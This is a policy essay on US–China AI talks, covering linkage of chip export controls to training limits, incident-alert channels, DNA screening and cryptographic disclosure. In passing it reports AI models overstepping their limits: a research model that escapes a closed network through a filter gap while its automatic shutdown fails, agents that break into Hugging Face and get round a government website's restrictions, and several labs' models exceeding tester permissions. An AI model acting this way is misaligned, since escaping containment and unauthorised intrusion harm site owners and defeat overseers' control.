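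Trump has also given little sign of wanting such restraints. The Straits Times reports that when he agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Even if Beijing had been ready to discuss a training limit without raising export controls, Washington might not have been willing to discuss one.

### The same officials for tariffs, minerals and AI

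The two governments kept AI more separate from trade in 2024 than they do now. Chhabra, Center and Yang were not responsible for tariffs or farm exports. Since September 2026, Bessent and He have led both the economic negotiations and the AI dialogue. China's commerce ministry, which announced the first session, also issues export licences for rare earths and has threatened countermeasures against Washington's latest chip restrictions.

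This arrangement has advantages. Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents, which the Geneva delegations mostly lacked, and they can try to keep trade disputes from disrupting the AI talks. They also meet often. Greer and Li could discuss AI in Manhattan without a new forum because they were already there to discuss tariffs.

An official who handles tariffs, minerals and AI can easily trade a concession on one for a concession on another. Suppose Beijing values a working incident channel at 5 and a relaxation of chip controls at 20. If different officials ran the two negotiations, the Chinese AI team would accept the channel. An official in charge of both might delay it if he thought this would raise the chance of relaxation by more than 25 percentage points, since a quarter of 20 is 5. Beijing would then have chosen to link the channel to chip controls, even though nothing in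 the channel's substance required it.

There is no public sign that He has done this. The arrangement also leaves less room for technical experts, who would have to decide what counts as an incident and how to test a model. Working-level teams continued the Manhattan talks into a second day, but neither government has said who was on them.

### AI talks that depend on summits

The timing of the AI talks has depended on the leaders' summits from the start. The summit in California led to the Geneva talks, the one in Beijing led to the Manhattan talks, and the November dialogue was due around the summit in Shenzhen. Summits give officials a deadline and a reason to produce something, but a dispute serious enough to cancel a summit would probably delay the AI talks too.

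Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, is more hopeful. He told the Associated Press in September that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make the relationship's stability "more durable and institutionalized". This fairly describes the trade talks. The Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi agreed to in May, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, the day after Huang resigned, and its agricultural working group was due to meet soon afterwards, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two governments publicised that meeting but have said much less about any separate session on AI. The scandal did not stop the board from meeting, so it is probably not the main reason the AI dialogue is less developed.

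The next opportunity for talks is the G20 summit in Miami later in December 2026, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year. Garcia Herrero advises Xi's team to "negotiate night and day" with friendly American officials before then to stop further export controls. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. Any discussion of AI between Bessent and He in Miami would therefore take place while chips, tariffs and minerals were still unsettled.

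## Trading chips for safety commitments, or refusing to

The two governments could bargain over chips and safety together instead of trying to keep them apart. Washington would allow more chip sales to China, and in return Beijing would accept limits on AI training. Most American writers on the subject reject such a trade, and both governments left export controls out of their September 2026 talks. Research on issue linkage helps explain what a trade might achieve and how it could go wrong.

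### How linking issues can create a deal

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most well-known attempts at linkage came from countries using their strength on one issue to get their way on another. They added mutual benefit as a second motive, since two countries that care most about different issues can both gain by trading concessions.

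In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) treated the list of issues as something negotiators choose. Adding or removing an issue can create a deal that both sides prefer to no deal. It can also destroy a possible deal, or let the stronger side take more.

An example with invented numbers shows how a trade of chips for safety might work. A limit on training would benefit the United States by 6 points but harm China by 2, so China refuses it. Looser chip controls would benefit China by 5 points but harm the United States by 3, so the United States refuses them. If the two governments agree to both, each has a net gain of 3 points.

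| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Training limit alone | +6 | −2 |
| Looser chip controls alone | −3 | +5 |
| Both together | +3 | +3 |
| Both, if the extra chips add to the danger | −1 | +3 |
| Training limit, after Washington withdraws the chips | +6 | −2 |

Some evidence suggests that linkage works. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) compared successful and failed talks on European military alliances between 1860 and 1945 and found that an offer of trade substantially raised the chance of agreement. He later found no such benefit for 1815 to 1859, when governments placed less value on trade offers, though he had few cases from that period. In *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, Davis (2004) studied American trade talks with Japan and Europe. She found that both were more willing to open their farm markets when formal negotiating rules tied agriculture to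 industrial goods, because the link gave domestic industries a stake in the outcome and the rules made the link credible.

Neither study is a close match for AI. The governments in them were negotiating with prospective allies or friendly trading partners, and no institution ties American chip policy to Chinese safety rules. Offering trade also did not worsen the problem that an alliance was meant to solve.

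### When the payment adds to the danger

Chips given in return for a training limit could make the limit less useful. China might use them for a secret training run, or to run hacking models that the limit did not cover. If the agreement collapsed, China would resume the race with more computing power. Suppose these dangers cut the limit's value to the United States from 6 to 2. The package is then worth 2 − 3 = −1 to Washington, so Washington refuses it. In the payoff formula, the loss of 4 belongs in *c* because it occurs only when the limit is combined with looser controls.

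A smaller package might still work. If the harms and benefits of the chips both rise in proportion to their number, a deal for half the chips would leave the United States with a gain of 2.5 and China with a gain of 0.5. On these numbers, both sides gain from any offer between 40% and about 85% of the original chips. Below that range Beijing has no reason to accept the limit, and above it Washington has no reason to offer the chips.

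AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests that Washington aim for a fixed advantage in computing power instead of the largest possible one, and tie the quality of exported chips to that of China's own. The number of chips matters as much as their quality, since many of the world's largest AI supercomputers still use H200s. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s.

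Washington could also offer something other than chips. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes that auditors test all models, including Chinese open-weight ones, for risks such as hacking, bioweapons and loss of control. American websites and cloud companies would be allowed to host foreign open models only if they passed. Chinese developers would then have a commercial reason to make their models safer, and the reward would not add to their computing power. The reward would be modest, though, because many American companies already use Chinese models, and it would not compensate China for forgoing a larger training run.

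Linkage also affects whether governments keep their promises. Spagnolo's *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation* (2001) models two countries that face the same choices repeatedly. When issues are separable, linking them discourages cheating, because a country that cheats on one can lose cooperation on all. But some issues are "complements", meaning that a country gains more by cheating on both at once than by cheating on each separately. Chips and training limits may be complements, since a country that diverts chips from their approved use gains more if it also breaks the limit. In Spagnolo's model, linking complements can harm cooperation if it prevents governments from handing the issues to independent agencies that would not cheat on both together.

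### If Washington withdraws the chips

Suppose China accepts the training limit and Washington later stops the chip sales. China is left with a loss of 2 and a reason to quit, while the United States does better than under the full bargain. Beijing would anticipate this. If it could not leave the agreement, it should accept the full package only if it put the chance of Washington stopping sales below 60%. With half the chips, it would gain only 0.5, so it should refuse if that chance is above 20%. The smaller package is safer for Washington, but it gives Beijing less to offset the risk of a broken promise.

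China could leave the agreement, but it could not recover the training time it had given up. Washington has a similar worry, because China could take the chips, which keep working for years, and then abandon the limit. Delivering the chips in small batches, each after an inspection, would reduce what either side could lose at once.

Washington has already reversed itself over the H20. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) argues that this led Chinese officials to expect Washington to cut off the H200 too, once Chinese companies had learned to build competitive models with it. The reversals were also costly for Nvidia, which had to write off $5.5 billion because of the April 2025 H20 ban.

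The essay also compares China's chip policy with its treatment of Visa and Mastercard. For years Beijing kept them out of domestic payments, although their networks were better, so that China UnionPay could develop. If it now values self-sufficiency in the same way, American chips are worth less to it than Washington assumes. In the example, the full package fails if the chips are worth less than 2 to China. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) similarly attributes the absence of chip controls from the May summit partly to Beijing being in less of a hurry for relief.

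A president might also be unable to keep the American side of the bargain. *Linkage Politics* models how the breakdown of a domestic bargain can bring down an international one. Here the domestic bargain would be with Congress, where one pending bill would let members block individual chip licences. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that changes in American policy also disrupt industrial planning in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, allies whose help Washington needs.

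### Safety in parallel

Sheehan wants no bargaining. Under his "AI safety in parallel" proposal, each country would reduce risks for its own security, whatever the other did. Talks would help each side learn better methods and see what the other was doing. He does not expect the two governments to trust each other's promises, but American officials could often tell from a discussion whether their Chinese counterparts had thought seriously about a danger, which would help them predict what China might do.

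Sheehan opposes offering chips for safety because he thinks safety work requires "a genuine and sustained desire" to solve the problem. If Chinese officials want only looser export controls, he would walk away. His reasoning is convincing for research and testing, which a reluctant government could easily do badly, but less so for a limit on computing power. A data centre that stays within the limit poses the same danger whether its government believes in the limit or accepted it in exchange for chips.

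Thorbecke also wants to keep the talks separate from the economic contest, and she opposes trading chip access or tariff truces for safety promises. She would count the talks a success if each side saw enough of the other's fears and precautions to stop using suspicion as an excuse for recklessness. She also wants more unofficial meetings. Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen of these since 2023.

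The best objection to Sheehan's approach is that self-interest may favour racing. In the training game, when each country thinks the danger is low, it does better by racing, whatever its rival does, and knowing more about the rival's precautions does not change that. Such knowledge helps most when each side would hold back if it expected the other to do the same. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough and treats binding agreements as a bonus. He defends the approach as a realistic start, and it leaves the two governments free to try something more ambitious later.

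### Using the American lead to obtain limits

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at President Biden's National Security Council and earlier worked on arms control with Russia, wrote *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* just before the May 2026 summit. He argues that Beijing will not accept real constraints while it believes it can catch up. He sees three ways to change this. Washington could loosen its controls and hope China behaves well, wait for an AI disaster to frighten Beijing, or apply "maximum pressure" by closing the gaps in the controls.

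McGuire favours maximum pressure and a dialogue confined to safety. He estimates that much tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He thinks China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would keep its own promises because superior American models could detect cheating. Dodge and Hochberg also want to deny China technology, but they reject any agreement on limits, whereas McGuire sees denial as the way to get one.

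McGuire writes that Trump's goal in Beijing should be to create the conditions for a later safety agreement, not to reach one. MacCarthy and Schonander, two technology policy analysts, misstate this order when they cite him as someone who wants the dialogue itself to aim for constraints on both countries.

His plan depends on how much Chinese companies still rely on American computing power. He calls them "extremely dependent" and estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms. But the Brookings essay on the chip market argues that Chinese companies can meet their needs with domestic chips, and that their evasion of the controls through foreign data centres seems marginal. If so, closing the gaps would do less to extend the lead. Chinese developers' complaints about shortages suggest that McGuire is closer to right about the present,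 though his estimate of a lead of up to two years is a guess.

A more serious problem is that a larger lead, though it might make China keener on an agreement, would give Washington less reason to accept limits itself. In the version of the training game where the United States was ahead, it preferred a limit once the chance of a catastrophe was above 3%. If a wider lead raised its payoff for racing from 80 to 95, that threshold would rise to 4.5%.

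The history McGuire cites also gives his plan limited support. He notes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantive on nuclear weapons until the Cuban missile crisis, then signed two agreements within nine months. That suggests shared fear matters more than one side's superiority, although he understandably does not want to wait for a disaster. The Soviet Union did sign the 1963 test ban when it had far fewer warheads than the United States, but the treaty let it keep improving them.

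### Exchanging information without bargaining

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that technical experts use the talks to exchange methods. They would start with a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would adopt a safeguard in return for a concession. The model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which each government affirmed a policy it already considered sensible.

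MacCarthy and Schonander would also exclude several disputes from the talks. They argue that Washington should not press China to give up open-weight models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to weaken its companies, and that the two sides should discuss export controls separately, if at all. They do allow for a commitment to make contact when something urgent happens, which is close to what the governments agreed in September.

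MacCarthy and Schonander disagree with McGuire about what the failed Geneva talks of 2024 showed. McGuire takes the Chinese complaints about export controls as proof that Beijing saw the talks as a way to get technology. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the mismatch between the delegations, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats. They want both sides to send senior officials together with experts. Better delegations might improve the discussion, but if McGuire is right, Chinese experts would also arrive with instructions to bring up access to chips.

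The main objection to only exchanging information is that each developer can still train whatever it likes. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* argued that the two governments should also explore ways to manage how fast the most advanced AI develops. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that red lines and limits on releases might come later, once the exchanges have built some trust. But they also say that safety talks should not be used to limit the capabilities of Chinese models, which seems to rule out a training limit even then.

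MacCarthy and Schonander do not call for looser export controls, though MacCarthy alone had argued for them in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026). He argued that strict controls made sense if superintelligence was close, since a delay of a few years could give the United States a permanent lead. But he thought progress from larger training runs had stalled. If so, the controls mainly cost American companies sales and encouraged Chinese competitors.

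That premise looks much weaker now. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, whose hacking ability MacCarthy himself later called the turning point that revived the AI talks. Z.ai and Moonshot have since used further training to make their models much better at hacking, which suggests that computing power still matters. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* raises another objection, that Beijing would accept advanced American chips while still pursuing self-sufficiency. MacCarthy's commercial argument has also weakened, because Beijing has since kept Chinese companies from buying the H200s that Washington approved.

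### Conditional cooperation before China catches up

*Before parity*, an unsigned essay published in April 2026, recommends "restrained advantage and conditional cooperation". It assumes that China will soon match Mythos, and argues that Washington should use the time before then to set rules it would want China to follow later. When a new model crosses an agreed ability threshold, the country that built it would allow a "defensive catch-up period" in which others could repair their software. China would promise to do the same if its models overtook America's. Closer cooperation would depend on measurable changes in China's hacking activity.

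The essay also proposes a trade that does not involve chips. In return for Chinese restraint, Anthropic's engineers would use Mythos, with a cap on usage, to look for flaws in selected Chinese companies' software. This could reduce a shared danger without giving China the model or more computing power. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that a cyberattack that stopped Chinese factories would also hurt their customers abroad.

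Both governments would probably object. Chinese companies would have to reveal their code and its weaknesses to an American developer. By July, according to MacCarthy, Chinese authorities were telling users to remove Anthropic's models because of alleged surveillance risks. On the American side, the industry analyst Paul Triolo called Chinese access to the latest models "politically radioactive". The offer would also lose its value quickly, since by September Z.ai had reportedly caught up with Mythos Preview at building attacks.

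*Before parity* also expects no credible conversation between the two countries about controlling AI until China has comparable abilities, which makes the reciprocal restraint it proposes hard to achieve in the meantime. This contradicts McGuire, who expects a wider gap to make Beijing more cooperative. The essay warns that the further behind China thinks it is, the more reason it has to turn to sabotage. A country that is far behind may want limits on its rival, but it may also prefer an attack to an agreement that leaves it behind.

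### Whether leaving export controls out is neutral

Sheehan, McGuire, and MacCarthy and Schonander disagree about chip controls, but all want them kept out of the safety talks. Keeping them out favours neither side in talks about a line for reporting accidents, because the line is worth much the same whatever happens to chip policy. It favours Washington in talks about a training limit, because the limit alone leaves China worse off by 2 in the example, and a concession on chips that could make up for the loss is ruled out.

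Sebenius's analysis allows for this, since removing an issue can benefit one side at the other's expense. He cites the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who argued in 1962 that people exercise power by keeping subjects off the agenda as well as by winning arguments about them. If the talks exclude export controls, Washington can still tighten them whenever it likes, as it did in November with the rule on rented chips.

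Weaker countries often want to link issues for the same reason that stronger ones want to separate them. Haas, in *Why Collaborate?*, a 1980 article, argued that governments redefine which issues belong together as their knowledge and aims change. According to *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011), a blog post that disputes his view, he called the package of ocean issues in the Law of the Sea negotiations "premature". In his account, weaker countries had assembled the package as a bargaining strategy, and its parts had little in common except the sea. Chips and training limits are much more closely connected, so Beijing could raise export controls in talks on a training limit without inventing a link.

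The exclusion also protects China in some ways. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep both export controls and pressure over open-weight models out of the talks, and Beijing can still restrict minerals without having to defend that in the safety talks. But if Beijing cannot raise what it most wants, it has little reason to offer much. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times predicted before the September talks that they would produce only "a handful of toothless risk management clauses".

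A more even-handed rule would be a standstill, in which the United States added no chip controls and China added no mineral restrictions while the talks continued. But to agree on one, the two governments would have to negotiate over export controls.

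## Which AI risks could be handled apart from the rivalry

Washington and Beijing could settle some AI issues without a standstill on export controls, because those issues have little to do with chips. Four questions help to pick them out:

1. Does the measure restrain a contested capability?
2. Does it reveal contested information, such as how a company trains its models?
3. Can each side see whether the other complies without access to its chips or weights?
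4. Would each side want the measure whether it was ahead or behind?

For an issue that separates easily, the answers are no, no, yes and yes. The term *c* in the payoff formula is large for a measure that restrains a contested capability, reveals a secret or appeals only to the country that is behind. The question about access covers measures that are harmless in themselves but require inspections that could do harm, because inspectors might find smuggled chips.

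| Issue | Restrains a contested capability? | Reveals contested information? | Compliance visible without chips or weights? | Wanted whoever leads? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear launch | Hardly | No | No | Yes |
| Incident alerts | No | A little | Partly | Mostly |
| Biological misuse | Hardly | Little for DNA orders, more for model tests | Largely | Yes |
| Criminal cyberattacks | Not if the rules cover only criminals | Some | Partly | Mostly |
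| Exchange of testing methods | No | Depends on the detail | Partly | Mostly |
| Limits on publishing weights | Yes, mainly China's | Little | Yes | No |
| Limits on training | Yes | Yes | Only for the largest sites | Only if both fear the danger enough |

These ratings are rough judgements, and some questions matter more than others. Being able to check whether a rival complies matters only if the rival would gain by cheating, and it matters more the larger that gain would be.

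### Nuclear launch

In Lima, Biden and Xi promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. Neither government can check that the other is keeping the promise, because neither can inspect the other's nuclear command system. This matters less than it would for a limit on AI training, because a government that let a machine decide on a launch would endanger itself too. Both countries also had their own reasons to make the promise. Congress adopted a similar policy the following month, and a 2021 Chinese position paper had warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

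The promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control still depends a little on the rivalry. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to help it launch its missiles even if an attack killed its leaders. If Beijing came to fear that American AI could find its missiles and submarines, it might want something similar, with less human control.

An issue that is separate from the chip dispute can still get caught up in another one. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, recalls that even this one-sentence commitment took more than a year to negotiate (Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*). Russia had opposed similar wording in international bodies, so China would expose a difference with Moscow by agreeing to it.

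In September 2026 American and Chinese security experts proposed going further by putting nuclear systems off limits, requiring human control over major cyberattacks and setting up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. Baptista and Chen (2026) explain in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, a government might have only minutes to work out whether its rival was responsible. The proposed rules would be harder to separate from the rivalry than the Lima promise because they restrain attacks that armed forces may want to make, and because the victim of a cyberattack cannot see whether a person approved it.

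### Biological misuse and crime

A person who has designed a pathogen with an AI model's help still needs the DNA, which specialised companies make to order. These companies can compare each order with a database of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Under a 2024 US framework, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that screen, though President Trump ordered a revision in May 2025. China's 2021 Biosecurity Law requires buyers of listed biological equipment and agents to register them, but does not set out how to screen DNA orders. GenScript, a large supplier with factories in Nanjing, helped found an industry group whose members screen voluntarily.

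Screening synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences does not limit any technology that either country is withholding from the other, and outsiders can check the screening by placing test orders. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. American and Chinese officials could agree to run such tests on their own suppliers and publish the results. Each country would want the other's suppliers to pass, regardless of which was ahead in AI, because a customer turned away in one country can order from the other.

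Safeguards inside the models are harder to share, but each country can at least test the other's public models. *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, a 2026 Foreign Affairs essay by Knight and Singer, cites American government tests of DeepSeek's May 2025 model, R1-0528. When testers used standard tricks to get round its safeguards, the model gave harmful answers 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institution, tested 18 models and found biological and chemical risks in most of them. In Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US China dialogue*, participants in seven years of unofficial US–China talks also describe biological and cyber risks as shared concerns.

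Police cooperation against hackers has a longer history. In 2015 Obama and Xi agreed to help each other investigate cybercrime and to set up a hotline for it. China signed a United Nations convention on cybercrime in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. Both countries want to stop gangs that use AI to rob banks. But governments use the same skills as criminal hackers to spy, and each accuses the other of sheltering or hiring hackers. An investigator who explains how he traced a criminal may also reveal how his government traces spies. The rules easiest to keep apart from the rivalry would therefore be narrow ones, such as a duty to answer within a day when the other country asks for help with an attack on a hospital.

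### Testing methods, weights and training

The two governments already plan to exchange good practice on testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). To keep such exchanges safe, Knight and Singer suggest discussing how to look for dangers but not what the tests find. For example, a study might use a harmless laboratory task in place of a dangerous one to measure whether an AI model helps people with different levels of expertise carry it out. Officials could compare security rules and substitute tasks without revealing how their experts get the most out of a model. Knight and Singer's proposal would also allow discussion of the filters and restrictions that surround a finished model, but not of methods that need access to its inner workings.

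Their rule would reduce but not stop the leakage that comes with sharing safety methods. One such method uses language models instead of human experts to probe for weaknesses, and a developer could use the same technique to train a model to hack better. Castro, writing in China Daily, points out that joint testing and incident reporting do not require the two countries to have the same laws, but they would still have to decide how much detail to share.

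Limits on publishing model weights are the easiest of the seven to check, because anyone can see when a company posts a model for download. They are still hard to separate from the rivalry, because China would give up more than the United States and easy checking would make that loss more certain. The United States currently has no export control on weights, and China's government promotes open models even though its 2025 safety framework warns that they make misuse easier.

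A limit on training faces almost every difficulty, and President Trump does not want one. He told reporters after Xi's visit in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon (2026), *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press). The existing restraints are private. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold for longer (Fortune (2026), *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

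### An alert about OpenAI's September incident

On 20 September 2026, the day Bessent proposed the incident channel in Manhattan, OpenAI had an incident that might have tested it. An unreleased research model, working on a question in an environment that should have been closed to the internet, found a gap in the network's filters and contacted an outside chatbot, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff ended the run by hand only two and a half hours later.

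The European Union's code of practice for AI developers offers one template for incident reports. Signatories must describe the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the model's role, the root cause and the corrective action within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025)). A government trying to work out whether it is under attack needs less detail, but much sooner. The convention on nuclear accidents that governments adopted in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, is a closer match. It requires a country to tell others promptly when and where an accident happened and how the radiation may spread, but not to hand over the design of its reactor.

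A useful message to Beijing about the September incident could have covered these points:

| What Washington would tell Beijing | Why Beijing would need to know | What it would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| A company's model reached the internet during research, and no official ordered it | To rule out an American attack | That a leading laboratory's containment had failed |
| When the escape began, and whether the model was still running | To judge how urgently to act | How quickly the company detects and stops an escape |
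| Which outside services the model had contacted, and whether any were in China | To search the right computers | Little |
| Whether it had copied its weights or stolen passwords | To know whether stopping the run would end the danger | Perhaps something about its hacking skill |
| What kind of gap it had used | To look for the same gap in Chinese laboratories | A method that another model or a hacker might use |
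| Whom to call, and when to expect more | To ask questions | Nothing |

Washington could leave the model's size, training method, test scores and the question it was working on out of an alert. Chinese analysts would still learn that OpenAI had an unreleased model that could escape, and that the company's emergency shutdown did not work. The second fact would be useful to a saboteur. In this case the alert would have done little harm, because OpenAI published both facts within a week. An alert gives away more when the company would otherwise have kept the incident secret.

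Beijing could not rule out that an American official was involved, though it could check the message against records from any Chinese service the model had contacted. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks agreed contacts and a severity scale would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis, and that the two sides do not need to trust each other first (Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

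This incident probably would not have counted under Bessent's proposal, which covers events serious enough to affect national security. OpenAI's governance framework defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and the September model caused far less. But a channel used only after that much damage would rarely give a warning. The governments could instead require an alert whenever a model is still running outside its operator's control or has entered computers in the other country. Under that rule, Washington would have had to send a message as soon as the automatic shutdown failed.

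A lower threshold would also mean more messages. During the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot went beyond what their testers had allowed, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026). If every case led to an urgent call, officials might stop treating the calls as urgent. They could report minor cases in a monthly summary instead.

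An alert would have to start with OpenAI, since no official could see the run. Companies can be slow to report such things. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on an Australian government website for health statistics in June, and that the Australian authorities did not hear about it until September. Officials in Washington would then have to decide whether to tell Beijing. The Treasury leads the dialogue and CAISI has the technical knowledge, while intelligence agencies might object to revealing anything. If the message needed the president's approval, someone at OpenAI might well have stopped the run before it was sent.

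The two governments could notify each other of incidents faster by agreeing on a form with a few fixed items, which a duty officer could send immediately. Senior officials would approve any further detail. Since November 2025, China has required operators of its critical networks to report serious cyber incidents within an hour, so Chinese officials might hear of an incident sooner than American ones. But no public rule specifies when Chinese officials must inform Washington.

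The existing lines are too slow. The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice for a call, according to logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. If the Pentagon had asked for a call when OpenAI's alarm went off, the call would have started about 45 hours after the run ended. A faster line would help only if the other side answered. Chinese officials did not answer American calls after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided in 2001.

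A later message could describe the fix. In October OpenAI stopped letting its most advanced models use the internet during training (Campbell 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). A Chinese developer could copy that precaution without learning anything about how OpenAI's models work.

### A secret weakness in shared cryptography

Cryptography protects bank transfers, software updates and private messages in both countries. China has its own national ciphers, but Chinese banks, exporters and websites also use international ones to deal with the rest of the world. A weakness in the international ciphers therefore endangers both countries, but it is also valuable to a government that can use it to read other countries' messages.

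AI companies have begun to find such weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI said in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, released on 5 December 2026, that they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They said they had informed the US government and saw no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency, which protects American secrets and intercepts foreign ones, asked both companies to pause the research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, but the companies announced no pause.

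A duty to tell Beijing about these weaknesses would fail on all four questions. Disclosure would take away a means of spying and reveal how an attack works. Nobody could tell whether a government was withholding a weakness it had found. The country with the best AI would find the most weaknesses, so it would have the most to lose by sharing them.

Keeping a software flaw secret also creates risks for the country that does it. The National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret until someone stole its tool for exploiting the flaw and published it. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack used that tool to lock computers around the world, including some at Chinese universities and petrol stations. If a year of secrecy is worth 10 units to Washington, and an attack by someone else who found the flaw would do 40 units of harm, secrecy is worthwhile only if the chance of such an attack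 is below 25%. AI is likely to raise that chance, because several companies run similar models and comparable open models follow within months. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), because discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

Governments can get around this problem by recommending a replacement without explaining what is wrong with the original. American officials did roughly this in early December, when they publicly urged a faster move away from some of the cryptography now in use. A Chinese bank could act on that advice without learning how to attack anyone. But Beijing might distrust the replacement. In 2013, leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency had planted a weakness in an American standard for generating random numbers,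 and the agency responsible for the standard later withdrew it. In 2025, China asked cryptographers to propose new algorithms for its own standards. If the two countries adopt different algorithms, they will share fewer weaknesses and have less reason to warn each other.

### Three lists of issues for the talks

Specialists who favour talks disagree about which risks to discuss. Knight and Singer want a narrow technical conversation about risks such as engineered pathogens, autonomous cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals, and realistic fakes, all of which an individual could produce with an AI model's help.

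Sullivan's much longer list includes terrorists' use of AI for cyberattacks, new bioweapons, disinformation and lethal drones. It also includes accidental escalation between armed forces, a market crash set off by AI trading, and a powerful system that pursues aims its makers did not intend. Several of these would be hard to separate from the rivalry. A rule on drones would restrain weapons that both countries are building, and one on disinformation would run into Beijing's view that political criticism can be a security threat. AI trading looks easier, because stock exchanges could compare rules for halting a crash without revealing anything about advanced models.

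The Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, is most concerned about loss of control over AI. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly and Beall describe meetings in Shanghai and Beijing at which they argued that working together on such a risk "is not a concession". Knight and Singer mention models that copy themselves beyond human control, but their rule against discussing models' inner workings would exclude much of the research that might reveal whether a model is deceiving its operators. Their limits would help protect each country's secrets but make the talks less useful for addressing loss of control.

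Knight and Singer also disagree with Sullivan about who should talk. They recommend bringing in experts who are close to the Chinese government but outside it, with Britain's AI Security Institute helping when relations are bad. Sullivan values unofficial talks but thinks nothing can replace direct contact between governments. He is surely right about the incident channel, since an outside expert cannot assure Beijing on Washington's behalf that it did not order an attack. Outside experts may do better on testing methods, because they can keep meeting when officials have orders to stop. After the September summit, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), also from the institute, called for the two governments to develop "a habit of talking".

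### Whether the easy issues matter

The measures that are easiest to keep apart from the rivalry tend to require little of anyone. Lonergan writes that the new dialogue and channel would neither restrain innovation nor change the balance of power, and that they have no means of enforcement. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce the risk of misunderstanding, rather than as arms control. Lim and Kok report that Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, expects little change in the competition itself and notes that the plan leaves out the companies. If the greatest danger is losing control of a system that both countries are racing to build, warnings may inform each government of the disaster without preventing it.

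The objection that only minor measures can be separated from the rivalry is weaker for biological misuse. DNA screening is among the easiest measures to separate, yet it could stop an attack that would otherwise kill millions. The same is true of keeping nuclear weapons under human control. A measure can prevent great harm and still be separable if it has little effect on the contest, most clearly when neither government gains from the danger.

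Supporters of early talks also expect them to lead to further cooperation. The German Marshall Fund suggests that they could lay a foundation for serious coordination later, and Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues from a Chinese perspective for practical cooperation alongside competition. The best-known precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, two months before they signed the first nuclear test ban. The two governments later used it dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks. But the Cuban missile crisis had given them a reason for both agreements, so the hotline may have contributed little to the test ban.

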